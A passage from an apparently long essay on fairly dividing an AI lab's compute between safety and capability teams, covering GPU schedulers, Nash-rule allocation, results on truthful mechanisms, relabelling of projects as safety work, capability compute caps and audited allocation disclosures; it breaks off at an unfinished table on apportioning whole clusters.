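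Themis, the scheduler that Mahajan and colleagues built, measures fairness by finishing times:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{finishing time in the shared cluster}}{\text{finishing time alone on } 1/N \text{ of the cluster}},$$

where *N* is the number of applications, each a set of related training jobs. A value of at most 1 means that sharing has cost the application nothing. GPUs are on lease, and when leases expire, Themis offers them to the applications with the worst values of $\rho$. These bid by reporting what $\rho$ would be with different sets of GPUs, and Themis finds the allocation that maximises the product of $1/\rho$. This is the Nash rule with equal weights.

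To encourage honest bids, Themis then withholds part of each winner's allocation, according to how much its presence reduces the value the others receive. In the two-chip pool with equal entitlements, the Nash rule gives the safety team the 50 old chips and the capability team the 50 new ones. Without the safety team, the capability team would have had 200 points instead of 150, so the safety team keeps 150/200 of its chips, or 37.5. By the same calculation, the capability team keeps half of its 50. The withheld chips go at random to applications outside the auction. Each team now has less than half the pool's value by its own estimate. Themis relies on later rounds to make up for this, since an application that falls behind has a better chance of winning next time.

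Mahajan and colleagues replayed the company's workload and found that Themis was more than 2.25 times as fair as the best existing schedulers and used the cluster 5 to 250 percent more efficiently. Those figures come from one company's jobs in 2019, which were far smaller than a current lab's training runs.

Later schedulers handled mixtures of old and new GPUs. Chaudhary and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning*, start from each user's fair share of every GPU type. Their scheduler then trades automatically, as in the two-chip example, so that users whose jobs gain little from new GPUs exchange them for a larger number of old ones. They ran it on a cluster of 200 GPUs. Gavel (Narayanan and colleagues, *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads*, 2020) measures how fast each job runs on each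 GPU type and optimises how long the job spends on each. It shortened average completion times by a factor of up to 3.5 compared with policies that ignore these differences. In *Shockwave*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) returned to the market with budgets, applied it to jobs whose speed changes as they train, and reported a twofold improvement in fairness over existing fair schedulers.

A lab could adapt Themis's measure to unequal entitlements by comparing each team's finishing time with the time it would take alone on its own fraction of the cluster, such as a fifth for safety. The lab would have to count teams instead of applications, because otherwise a team could enlarge its share by launching more applications, just as a team can gain under the uniform rule by splitting in two.

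## What a team gains by misstating what compute is worth to it

With 50 new chips and 50 old ones, and entitlements of 80 and 20 percent, the weighted Nash rule gives the safety team 40 old chips and the capability team the other 60. That division depends on the capability team's report that a new chip is worth three old ones to it. Suppose it reports a ratio of $r$ instead, somewhere between 1 and 3, while the safety team honestly reports that it values both types equally. The capability team still appears to be the one that likes new chips more, so it still gets all of them. The rule now maximises $s^{0.2}(50r+50-s)^{0.8}$, where $s$ is the number of old chips for safety, and the solution is

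$$s=0.2\,(50r+50)=10(r+1).$$

| Capability's reported ratio | Old chips for safety | True value of capability's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 40 | 160 |
| 2 | 30 | 170 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 175 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 179 |

In the market version of the rule, the capability team buys both old and new chips, so its report sets the price ratio. If it understates how much it values new chips, they become cheaper and old chips become more expensive, so the safety team, which spends all its tokens on old chips, gets fewer of them. The safety team can't counter this by misreporting too. While it buys only old chips, its report doesn't affect prices, and if it claims to value new chips more than the capability team does, it gets fewer chips.

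The lie carries some risk if the capability team doesn't know what the safety team will report. If the capability team reports 1.1 and the safety team reports 1.2, the safety team gets about 19 of the new chips. The capability team then gets 143 points, less than the 160 it is due.

When the capability team is entitled to 60 percent of the budget and the safety team to 40 percent, each can gain by lying. Honest reports give the capability team 150 points and the safety team 50. If only the capability team lies, claiming that a new chip is worth 1.25 old ones, it gets 155. If only the safety team lies, claiming that a new chip is worth 2.5 old ones, it gets 58. If both tell these lies, the safety team appears to value new chips more, so it gets 36 of them. These are worth 36 points to it, less than the 40 it is due, and the capability team gets 92 points instead of the 120 it is due.

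### An honest team keeps its entitlement

The safety team never falls below 20 old chips in the table, and this guarantee holds generally. The proof from market prices works for any valuations the teams report, so the Nash rule's division $A$ always satisfies $v_i(A_i)\ge w_i\,v_i(M)$, where $v_i$ is the valuation team $i$ reported. A team that reports honestly therefore gets at least its entitlement, whatever the other teams report.

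Teams that lie can therefore take only the surplus above an honest team's entitlement, which is 20 old chips in the example. This is true of any rule that is proportional by the values teams report. But the surplus is the main reason to ask teams about their values, since a pro rata split already gives each team its entitlement.

### Why an efficient rule rewards lying

Schummer (1997), in *Strategy-proof Allocation for Restricted Economic Domains*, shows that switching to another efficient rule would not remove the problem. When two parties with additive valuations divide two or more goods and always want more of each, any efficient and truthful rule must give everything to the same party every time.

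The proof is short for two types of chip. Whenever the capability team likes new chips relatively more, an efficient division must give either the safety team no new chips or the capability team no old ones. Of any two such divisions, one gives the capability team everything the other does and more, since its share grows from some of the new chips to all of them, and then to all of them plus some old ones. If different reports led to different shares, the team would always choose the report that gave it the larger share. The same holds for the safety team, so a truthful rule must use a single division $x$ for all such cases. By the same reasoning, it must use a single division $x'$ whenever the safety team likes new chips relatively more.

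Next, suppose both teams have the same ratio. Either team can obtain $x$ or $x'$ by reporting a slightly higher or lower ratio, so the rule must give each team at least as much value as it would get from $x$ or from $x'$. Because the ratios are identical, one team's gain is the other's loss, so both teams must be indifferent between $x$ and $x'$. This must hold at every ratio the teams might share, so $x$ and $x'$ must be the same division. The only divisions efficient in both cases give one team the whole pool.

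Restricting what teams can report doesn't help much. Schummer notes that the result still holds when each team has only four possible ratios to choose from, although some rules avoid it when there are only three.

Because the weighted Nash rule is efficient and gives both teams something, it can't always prevent a team from gaining by misstating what compute is worth to it. Settling for partial efficiency doesn't solve this when each party already owns some goods and must end up no worse off. Cho (2013) shows in *Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies* that no truthful rule can then guarantee to close even a small part of the gap to an efficient division. The proof uses parties that start with different goods, as when one team already holds the old cluster and the other the new one. It doesn't cover teams that start with equal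 fractions of everything, or with fractions set by their entitlements.

### The pro rata split and posted exchange rates

If everyone can see which chips are new and which are old, a lab can give up efficiency and keep the other guarantees by using the pro rata split. This split is truthful because it doesn't depend on what the teams report. It also creates no weighted envy, because team $j$'s share is worth $w_j\,v_i(M)$ to team $i$, and dividing by $w_j$ gives $v_i(M)$ for every share. However, the teams forgo all the gains from trade.

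A lab can recover some of those gains by posting an exchange rate before it hears from either team. Suppose it announces that teams may trade one new chip for two old ones, starting from the pro rata split. Each team says how many new chips it would like to buy or sell, and the smaller of the two amounts is traded. The safety team offers all 10 of its new chips and the capability team would take up to 20, so 10 are traded, which leaves the safety team with 30 points and the capability team with 170. Neither team can improve the rate by lying, and because each can refuse to trade, both keep their entitlements.

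This outcome is efficient, but the lab needs luck or good information to set a suitable rate. At four old chips for a new one, the capability team would refuse and the pro rata split would stand. The lab also can't base the rate on the teams' reports, including last quarter's, or the teams will have a reason to lie again. Schummer cites a theorem by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (1995) that suggests the lab has few alternatives. For parties that prefer mixtures of goods to extremes, trading at rates fixed in advance is the only kind of truthful rule that does not depend on the parties' names and prevents anyone from changing another's share without changing their own.

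### When only the teams know where the value lies

The types must be publicly visible here. Suppose a cluster runs one job at a time, so teams take turns, and only the team concerned knows when an hour's value to it will jump. The lab then can't split each type evenly, because it doesn't know where one type ends and the next begins.

*Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) gives a truthful and envy-free rule for cases where each party wants some parts of the resource, all equally, and has no use for the rest. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) applies the rule to separate objects, so it also fits chips that a team's software either can or cannot use. For every group of teams, the lab works out how much compute at least one member can use and divides by the number of members. It finds the group with the lowest figure, gives each member exactly that much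 usable compute, and repeats this with the remaining teams.

Suppose two teams with equal entitlements share 30 new chips and 70 old ones. The safety team can use both types, but the capability team's software runs only on the new ones. The number of usable chips per team is 30 for the capability team alone, 100 for the safety team alone and 50 for the two together. The capability team's figure is the lowest, so it gets the 30 new chips and the safety team gets the 70 old ones. If the capability team claimed it could use both types, it would get 50 chips, but at most 30 would be new, so it would gain nothing. If the safety team claimed it could use only new chips, it would get 15 instead of 70. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013), by Haris Aziz and Chun Ye, gives another rule that can handle unequal entitlements. For all-or-nothing valuations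 like these, it also prevents groups from gaining by lying together.

Chen and colleagues asked whether any deterministic rule is both truthful and proportional when parties value some parts more than others. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that none is, even if there are only two parties with equal entitlements, each places some value on every part, each valuation is constant within each of a finite number of blocks, and the rule may throw parts away.

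The proof assumes that such a rule exists and applies it to six cases. The cases are easiest to picture on a four-week calendar, although the rule determines where the blocks lie and the proof bases each new case on the rule's earlier results.

1. Both teams value all four weeks equally, so each must get exactly half the time. Say that safety gets weeks 1 and 2.
2. Capability now cares almost only about weeks 3 and 4. It could secure both by reporting as in case 1, so an honest report must also give it both.
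3. Safety now values weeks 3 and 4 twice as highly as weeks 1 and 2. It can't get more than two weeks in total, or the safety team in case 2 would have made this report. Proportionality then forces the teams to split each half of the calendar equally. Say that safety gets weeks 1 and 3.
4. Safety now cares almost only about week 1, and slightly prefers week 3 to weeks 2 and 4. It still gets weeks 1 and 3, which it could have had by reporting as in case 3.
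5. Safety values all weeks equally again, while capability wants weeks 1, 3 and 4 about equally and has almost no use for week 2. The division is the same as in case 1.
6. Safety is as in case 4 and capability as in case 5. Safety could get all of week 1 by claiming to value every week equally, so it must get nearly all of week 1. Capability can get hardly more than one week out of weeks 3 and 4, or the capability team in case 4 would have lied. But its fair half is about a week and a half, so it needs half of week 1 as well.

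The last two demands on week 1 contradict each other. Bu and colleagues also show that no truthful rule can guarantee even 97.5 percent of each party's fair share, so relaxing proportionality slightly doesn't help. It is still an open question whether a truthful rule could guarantee a much lower percentage.

The lab can divide compute fairly without rewarding misstatement if every team's valuation moves in the same direction over time, for example if every team values earlier compute at least as much as later compute. With two teams, the lab asks one of them when its valuation changes, cuts the calendar at those dates, and gives that team the later half of each block. The team's valuation is constant within each block, so it gets exactly half the total value. Reporting false dates can only leave it with the less valuable half of some block. The other team gets the earlier halves, which it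 values at half the total or more, and the lab doesn't need to ask about its valuation.

A large cluster is also easier to divide than a single machine. The lab can give the safety team a fifth of the new chips and a fifth of the old ones throughout the quarter, so that it doesn't matter when the value of compute to a team changes. The theorem is a real obstacle only for runs that need most of the cluster at once and for differences between chips that the lab can't observe.

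### Reported speedups in GPU clusters

Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found the same problem in working schedulers. They tested Chaudhary and colleagues' automatic trading scheme on three users whose jobs ran two, three and four times as fast on a new GPU as on an old one. When the first user claimed a speedup of 2.8 instead of 2, its throughput rose from 1.18 to 1.22 times that of an old GPU. A user could also gain from a similar lie under the scheduler Gavel.

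Their Theorem 3.2 states that a scheduler with optimal efficiency cannot be both envy-free and truthful. "Optimal efficiency" here means the greatest total throughput that the fairness conditions allow, with each user's throughput measured relative to the slowest GPU, and it is a stronger condition than Pareto efficiency. To reach that total, the scheduler gives the user with the smallest speedup just enough of the new GPU to prevent envy. If that user slightly overstates its speedup, the other user's share looks better than its own according to its report, so the scheduler has to give that user more.

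Mo and colleagues illustrate this with one old GPU, one new GPU and two users, whose speedups on the new GPU are 2 and 4. The first user gets the old GPU and a quarter of the new one, for a throughput of 1.5, the same as it would get from the other user's share. If it claims a speedup of 3, it gets a third of the new GPU and its true throughput rises to 1.67.

For users who might lie, they propose equalising everyone's reported throughput. They call this strategy-proof, but their definition covers only overstated speedups, and the capability team in the Nash example gained by understating. Understating also helps a user here. With honest reports, the two users share the new GPU equally and each has a throughput of 2. If the second user reports a speedup of 3 instead of its true 4, it gets 0.6 of the new GPU and its true throughput rises to 2.4. Even with honest reports, that user gets less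 than the 2.5 it would get from half of each GPU.

Their system measures speedups by running a few steps of a sample job on each type of GPU, which is more useful for a lab because it leaves teams much less to report. But users choose the sample, so a capability team could still submit a job that gains little from new chips.

### Withholding compute to make honesty pay

Businesses often use money to get honest reports, but a safety team can't easily pay for chips. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use withheld resources as the payment instead. Their Partial Allocation mechanism, which Themis adapted for its auctions, first finds the weighted Nash division $A$. For each team $i$ it then finds the Nash division $A^{-i}$ that the others would have without that team, and lets team $i$ keep only a fraction of its share:

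$$f_i=\left(\prod_{j\ne i}\left[\frac{v_j(A_j)}{v_j(A^{-i}_j)}\right]^{w_j}\right)^{1/w_i}.$$

Honesty is then the best policy because team $i$ ends up with a value of $f_i\,v_i(A_i)$, and raising that to the power $w_i$ gives

$$\frac{v_i(A_i)^{w_i}\prod_{j\ne i}v_j(A_j)^{w_j}}{\prod_{j\ne i}v_j(A^{-i}_j)^{w_j}}.$$

Team $i$'s report does not affect the denominator. The numerator is the product that the Nash rule maximises, so the team does best by reporting its true valuation.

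In the two-chip example, the capability team would have 200 points without the safety team and has 160 with it. The safety team would have 100 points alone and has 40. The fractions are therefore

$$f_S=\left(\frac{160}{200}\right)^{0.8/0.2}=0.8^4\approx 0.41,\qquad f_C=\left(\frac{40}{100}\right)^{0.2/0.8}\approx 0.80.$$

The safety team keeps 16.4 of its 40 old chips, and the capability team's share falls from 160 points to about 127. If the capability team falsely reports a ratio of 1.5, its share before the deduction is worth 175 points, but it keeps only 71 percent of that, or 124 points, so it now does worse by lying.

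However, the lab withholds about 36 of its 100 chips, and both teams fall below their entitlements of 20 and 160 points. Neither team has weighted envy, but both would do better under the pro rata split, which is just as truthful and needs no reports.

Cole and colleagues prove that a team always keeps at least $1/e$ of its Nash share, about 37 percent. To see why, compare the Nash division $A$ with any other division $B$. Moving a little way from $A$ towards $B$ cannot raise the product of values, and differentiating its logarithm turns this into

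$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{v_j(B_j)}{v_j(A_j)}\le 1.$$

Let $d_j$ be the proportional gain to team $j$ if team $i$ leaves. Setting $B=A^{-i}$, which gives team $i$ nothing, turns the inequality into $\sum_{j\ne i}w_jd_j\le w_i$. The deduction is largest when all the other teams gain in the same proportion, so

$$f_i\ge(1-w_i)^{(1-w_i)/w_i}.$$

The bound is 41 percent for an entitlement of 20 percent, so the safety team in the example gets the worst possible result for its size. It falls to 38 percent for an entitlement of 6 percent and approaches $1/e$ as the entitlement shrinks, so the worst case is worse for smaller teams.

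The mechanism does much better when teams want different things. If the capability team could use only new chips and the safety team only old ones, neither would reduce what the other could get, so both would keep their whole Nash shares, whereas the pro rata split would give the safety team just 10 usable chips. But Cole and colleagues show that, for *n* teams with equal weights, no truthful rule can guarantee every team more than $(n+1)/2n$ of its Nash value, which is three-quarters for two teams and approaches half as *n* grows.

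A lab could use the withheld chips to serve customers, as long as the chips don't return to the teams in a way that depends on the teams' reports. But executives would then gain customer capacity whenever the teams' interests clashed, and might come to like the mechanism for that reason.

### Drawing lots

Randomized rules can also get around the impossibility theorems. In *Truthful Fair Division*, Mossel and Tamuz (2010) consider rules that are truthful in expectation, meaning that no party can raise its average result by lying. One such rule cuts a calendar into *n* pieces that every team values equally according to its report, then assigns them at random. An honest team gets exactly 1/*n* of the total value whichever piece it draws. If a team lies, the pieces may differ in value to it, but they still average 1/*n* of the whole, so lying doesn't raise its expected share.

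Mossel and Tamuz's second method can give parties more than 1/*n*. It draws a division at random and checks whether every party reported a value above 1/*n* for its piece. If so, the division stands. Otherwise, everyone gets exactly 1/*n*. Since the draw doesn't depend on the reports, a party that lies can only block a division that would have given it more than 1/*n* or let through one that doesn't.

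A lab with visible chip types could use this idea to choose an exchange rate. Suppose it starts from the pro rata split and offers to swap the safety team's 10 new chips for old ones, at a rate drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 5 old chips per new one. Both teams accept if the rate is between 1 and 3, which happens 40 percent of the time. On average, the safety team gets 24 points and the capability team gets 164, and neither can fall below its entitlement. The expected gain is modest, but the lab doesn't have to know the teams' valuations.

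Bu and colleagues object to random rules because parties differ in their attitude to risk, may not trust the source of the randomness, and may feel unfairly treated after a bad draw. The first objection has some force in a lab, where a team with one important deadline can't average its luck over many quarters. Posting a random exchange rate avoids most of this problem, because the worst outcome is the pro rata split. Recent work on random rules mainly covers items that can't be split. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) turns to random rules because of the negative results for deterministic ones, and *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) still cites Bu and colleagues' theorem as the limit for deterministic cake cutting.

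### Lobbying headquarters

Lab teams mostly make their case to executives, not to an algorithm, and economists have studied how company divisions do this. In *The Capital Budgeting Process* (1996), Milton Harris and Artur Raviv model a division manager who knows how productive the division's projects are and wants more capital regardless. Headquarters sets a spending limit, lets the manager ask for more, and audits some of the requests. Because audits are costly, headquarters accepts some misallocation to limit exaggeration. The division gets too little capital when its projects are very productive and too much when they are not. As with Partial Allocation, the company uses its resources less well in order to get honest information.

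Managers can also spend their time gaining influence. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argue in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) that this can favour weak divisions, because their managers sacrifice less output when they lobby. The largest capability team therefore may not always win.

Evidence from inside one company suggests that managers' power influences how much money they get. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2013) drew on a multinational conglomerate's planned and actual allocations to its business units and a survey of the units' chief executives. After the company received unexpected cash, the more powerful managers got larger allocations and increased investment more than their less connected peers. Their units later performed worse, which suggests that the extra money hadn't gone to the best projects.

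One conglomerate is weak evidence about AI labs, but some of Kahn's sources described something similar at OpenAI, where the superalignment team's shortage of compute grew worse after Sutskever lost his standing. The finding also suggests that a safety team is most exposed when new compute arrives unexpectedly. A cluster added in the middle of a quarter is like unexpected cash, and if the safety team is entitled only to a share of the compute in the original budget, the new cluster goes to whoever has the most influence.

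## What counts as safety compute, and who checks

Once a lab promises its safety teams a fifth of the compute pool, every other team has a reason to describe some of its work as safety research. A team that wants more compute can relabel a project instead of exaggerating its needs, so the label becomes a claim that may be false.

Suppose a lab spends 10 of every 100 compute hours on testing whether its models deceive people and 90 on capability work. Ten of those 90 hours go to training models to follow instructions more reliably, which makes them easier to control and also more useful to customers. The lab then promises 20 percent to safety, moves the instruction-training group into its safety department and reports a split of 20 to 80. It has met its stated target without changing how it uses any of its compute. Deception testing still gets 10 hours, and half of the safety share also advances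 capability. The move need not be dishonest, since instruction training may well prevent harm.

### Relabelling a small project

The uniform rule removes the incentive to inflate a claim but not the incentive to relabel work. In the example of five teams sharing 100 hours, 20 hours are reserved for safety and 80 for capability, and the uniform rule applies within each side. The capability team that claims 60 hours could present a 5-hour project as safety research and claim the other 55 hours as capability work.

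| Team and original claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 60 | 26.7 | 26.7 + 5 |
| Capability, 50 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Capability, 30 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Safety, 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Safety, 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

The team gains 5 hours, all from the safety teams. Its remaining claim is still far above the ceiling on the capability side, so it loses nothing there, and the project is small enough for the safety side to fund in full. Relabelling the whole team would be a mistake, because three safety claimants would then get 6.7 hours each. Teams therefore benefit from relabelling small projects, which executives are also least likely to notice.

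### Where to draw the line

Most attempts to define the boundary come from proposals for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a definition. Restricting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, and should still do so when companies reframe their work to escape the label. Reasonable experts should also largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

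Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from capability work, though they would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to apply. They count doubtful cases as capability work because they think capping a harmless activity does less harm than failing to cap one that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

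That reasoning suits a cap on capability work better than a guaranteed share for safety. When a lab divides a pool between teams, misclassifying work in either direction takes hours away from some team. If the instruction-training group counts as capability, it must compete with large training runs for its 10 hours, and it would use two-thirds of a 15-hour cap. Its researchers might switch to a narrower project that does less for safety but is easier to classify. The deception-testing group benefits, however, because the lab must then find another 10 hours of plainly safety-related work to keep its promise.

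Larsen and Dean propose a stricter test, which counts compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Taken literally, this might leave almost nothing on the safety side. For example, an evaluation that catches a model deceiving its users helps developers fix the problem, and the repaired model is a better product. But Larsen and Dean also use a looser standard, describing non-capability research as having "minimal" side effects on capability. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, and think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capability compute in ways that greatly advance capability.

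The example disclosure, which does not describe a real company, suggests why the boundary of what counts as safety compute matters more to safety teams than to capability teams. The table shows it beside a second example, in which the same company has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of all compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
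| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If an auditor reclassified 2 points of "other R&D" in the first column as capability R&D, capability R&D would rise from 64 to 66 percent, a relative increase of about 3 percent. Other R&D would fall by half, from 4 to 2 percent. The original 4 percent may not all be safety research, since it may include narrow product development.

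Anthropic estimates that safety work took 6 percent of its R&D compute, about the same share as other R&D in the example (4 parts in 68). But Anthropic classifies work by its purpose, regardless of its effect on capability. If half of its safety work also advanced capability, only 3 percent of compute in the same week would count under Larsen and Dean's stricter wording. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the company's method, an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figures and someone to rerun its classifier on a random subsample of the work.

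IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes sorting work by danger instead. Its proposal would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from those activities to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. This avoids arguments about whether instruction training counts as safety work. But the proposal doesn't cover how to divide compute below the threshold, so a lab that has promised safety a standing share would still need a definition of safety work.

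### Where monitoring belongs

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20 percent to the compute that work uses. OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The company had also paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses.

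Monitoring makes harm less likely, so it seems natural to count it as safety compute. The difficulty is that it grows with the work it monitors. Suppose a lab monitors all its capability work at OpenAI's reported rate and counts the monitoring towards a 20 percent safety share. With $x$ hours of capability work and $r$ hours of safety research,

$$x+0.2x+r=100\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2x+r=20,$$

so $x=80$ and $r=4$. Monitoring takes 16 of the 20 safety hours. If the lab instead charges monitoring to the capability side, safety researchers get 20 hours, and the capability teams get 66.7 hours of work plus 13.3 of monitoring. OpenAI's system covers only the riskiest work, so the effect there would be smaller, but it would run in the same direction.

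Larsen and Dean put classifiers that check for misuse in a category separate from R&D. The records they propose also link each monitoring job to the work it monitors, so a lab could charge the cost to that work. This seems better when the promise is meant to support research teams. A lab could reasonably promise a share for safety in a broader sense, but it should then say how much of that share monitoring is likely to use.

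### Caps on capability research

A lab or a government can also limit capability compute directly. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress as AI systems improve their successors) by a year. They published the plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

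Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason to expect such caps to work. After allowing for growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. The argument uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

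In Larsen and Dean's example, capability work takes 66 percent of all compute, counting the customer use that feeds back into training. Cutting this share to 15 percent while labour stays the same would slow progress to $(15/66)^{0.45}$, or about 51 percent, of its previous pace.

A cap doesn't reserve any compute for safety teams, since the company can move everything above the limit to customers. In the second column of the table, most of the compute goes to customers. If a lab has a cap and a minimum safety share, relabelling a capability project as safety work both frees room under the cap and helps to fill the safety share.

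One alternative is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only older models for AI research, such as those from six months ago. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A lag still has the problem of classification, because somebody has to check that none of the company's internal work uses a restricted model.

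### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Under any of these rules, outsiders need to know where the compute went. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean set out a procedure:

1. The company logs every job and its GPU-hours. For a research job, the log gives the owner, type of chip, time, code and data, along with any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. For work serving customers, it also records whether the results feed into training.
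2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI systems and people classify each job as capability or non-capability work. The company also estimates idle compute, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and estimated error. It also describes a random sample of, for example, 30 non-capability projects.
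5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The ratio used to convert new chips into old ones can change the safety team's measured share before anybody classifies a job. Suppose the team has 20 of the old chips in the pool of 50 new and 50 old, which is a fifth of all the chips. If one new chip counts as two old ones, the team has 13.3 percent of the compute, and if it counts as three, the team has 10 percent. A promise of 20 percent should therefore fix the conversion ratio as well as the share.

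Checking a random sample of projects for relabelling takes little effort. Larsen and Dean would draw projects in proportion to their compute, so large ones are more likely to appear. If a fraction $q$ of the non-capability compute has the wrong label, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one mislabelled project is about $1-(1-q)^{30}$. That is 96 percent when $q$ is a tenth, but only 45 percent when $q$ is a fiftieth. Readers also have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they do so half the time, the chance that they catch at least one when $q$ is a tenth falls to 79 percent.

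According to Lifland, auditors must verify both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no other compute. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to defeat the audit.

Whether a 6 percent error is small depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6 percent of each reported figure, a reported 4 percent for other R&D could be anywhere from about 3.8 to 4.2 percent. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. In Greenblatt's model, this would make progress about 16 percent faster than the cap intended, so the cap would still have most of its intended effect. But the same error would be larger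 than the 4 percent reported for other R&D. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a cap but not to show that a safety team received its share.

### Cost, secrecy and judgement

Logging every job and reviewing the doubtful ones takes money and researchers' time. A lab already has to know which jobs are running on which chips to schedule them, so much of the extra expense probably comes from recording each job's purpose and paying reviewers. Anthropic's estimate for one week suggests that a company can produce at least a rough classification, but producing one every two weeks that withstands determined cheating is much harder.

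Companies also have reasons to keep the details secret, because a list of large research projects would show competitors what to try. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can limit outside review. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove what it said was confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

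An audit of compute could work in the same way, with public totals and confidential logs. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor's view of what counts as safety work, because the project descriptions they would need to judge for themselves are among the details a lab is most likely to withhold. The lab could still show those descriptions to its own safety teams, who are owed the share of compute and would quickly notice a capability project in their budget.

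Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor measures Anthropic has proposed, including compute allocation, which outsiders without such access would find much harder to do. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) says the technical tools for verifying a treaty between countries are not yet ready to deploy. Rival governments can't count on the cooperation that an auditor invited by a company would get.

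Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they are also "fairly easy to game". Even with better access, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the instruction-training project is safety or capability work. A lab could reduce this problem by reporting mixed work separately, as 10 hours of narrow safety work, 10 of mixed work and 80 of capability work, so that readers could apply whichever definition they preferred. For its own budget, the lab should also have each project classified before it starts, by someone whose team gains no hours from the decision.

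### Hours used and what they are worth

An auditor with good access can establish how many hours a team used, on which chips and roughly for what purpose. That is enough to check an entitlement stated in compute, but not proportionality or envy-freeness by the team's own valuation.

For example, the safety team with 20 old chips gets its full fair share if its experiments run equally well on both types, but only half of that share if they run three times as fast on new ones. The log is the same in both cases. The auditor could measure the difference in speed by running sample jobs on each type of chip, but that would not show how much the team values finishing sooner.

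The log also leaves out experiments the team never ran because it lacked compute, so it can't show how much compute the team needed. The auditor would have to ask the team, and a team hoping for a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate.

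## Whole machines and minimum run sizes

Under many of the rules so far, a team can receive 26.7 hours or 37.5 chips, but hardware often comes in larger pieces. A big training run needs many machines linked by a fast network, so a lab may have only a few suitable clusters to hand out in a quarter. The work can also be indivisible, even if the lab can divide its machines by the hour, because half the compute needed for an experiment on a large model may be worth nothing to a team.

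### Three identical clusters

Suppose the pool is three identical clusters, each of which must go to one team for the whole quarter. If the safety team is entitled to 20 percent of the pool and the capability team to 80 percent, they are due 0.6 and 2.4 clusters. Parliaments face the same problem, called apportionment, when they divide whole seats among states or parties in proportion to population or votes.

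Hamilton's method first gives each team its due rounded down, which is no clusters for safety and two for capability. The remaining cluster goes to the team with the larger fraction left over. Safety has 0.6 left over and capability 0.4, so safety gets the cluster.

Three other methods allocate clusters one at a time. If a team with entitlement $w$ already has $t$ clusters, its score is $t/w$ under Adams's method, $(t+\tfrac12)/w$ under Webster's and $(t+1)/w$ under Jefferson's. The team with the lowest score gets the next cluster, so each of the three lowest scores in a column below earns its team one cluster.

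| Score for | Adams | Webster | Jefferson |
|---|---|---|---|
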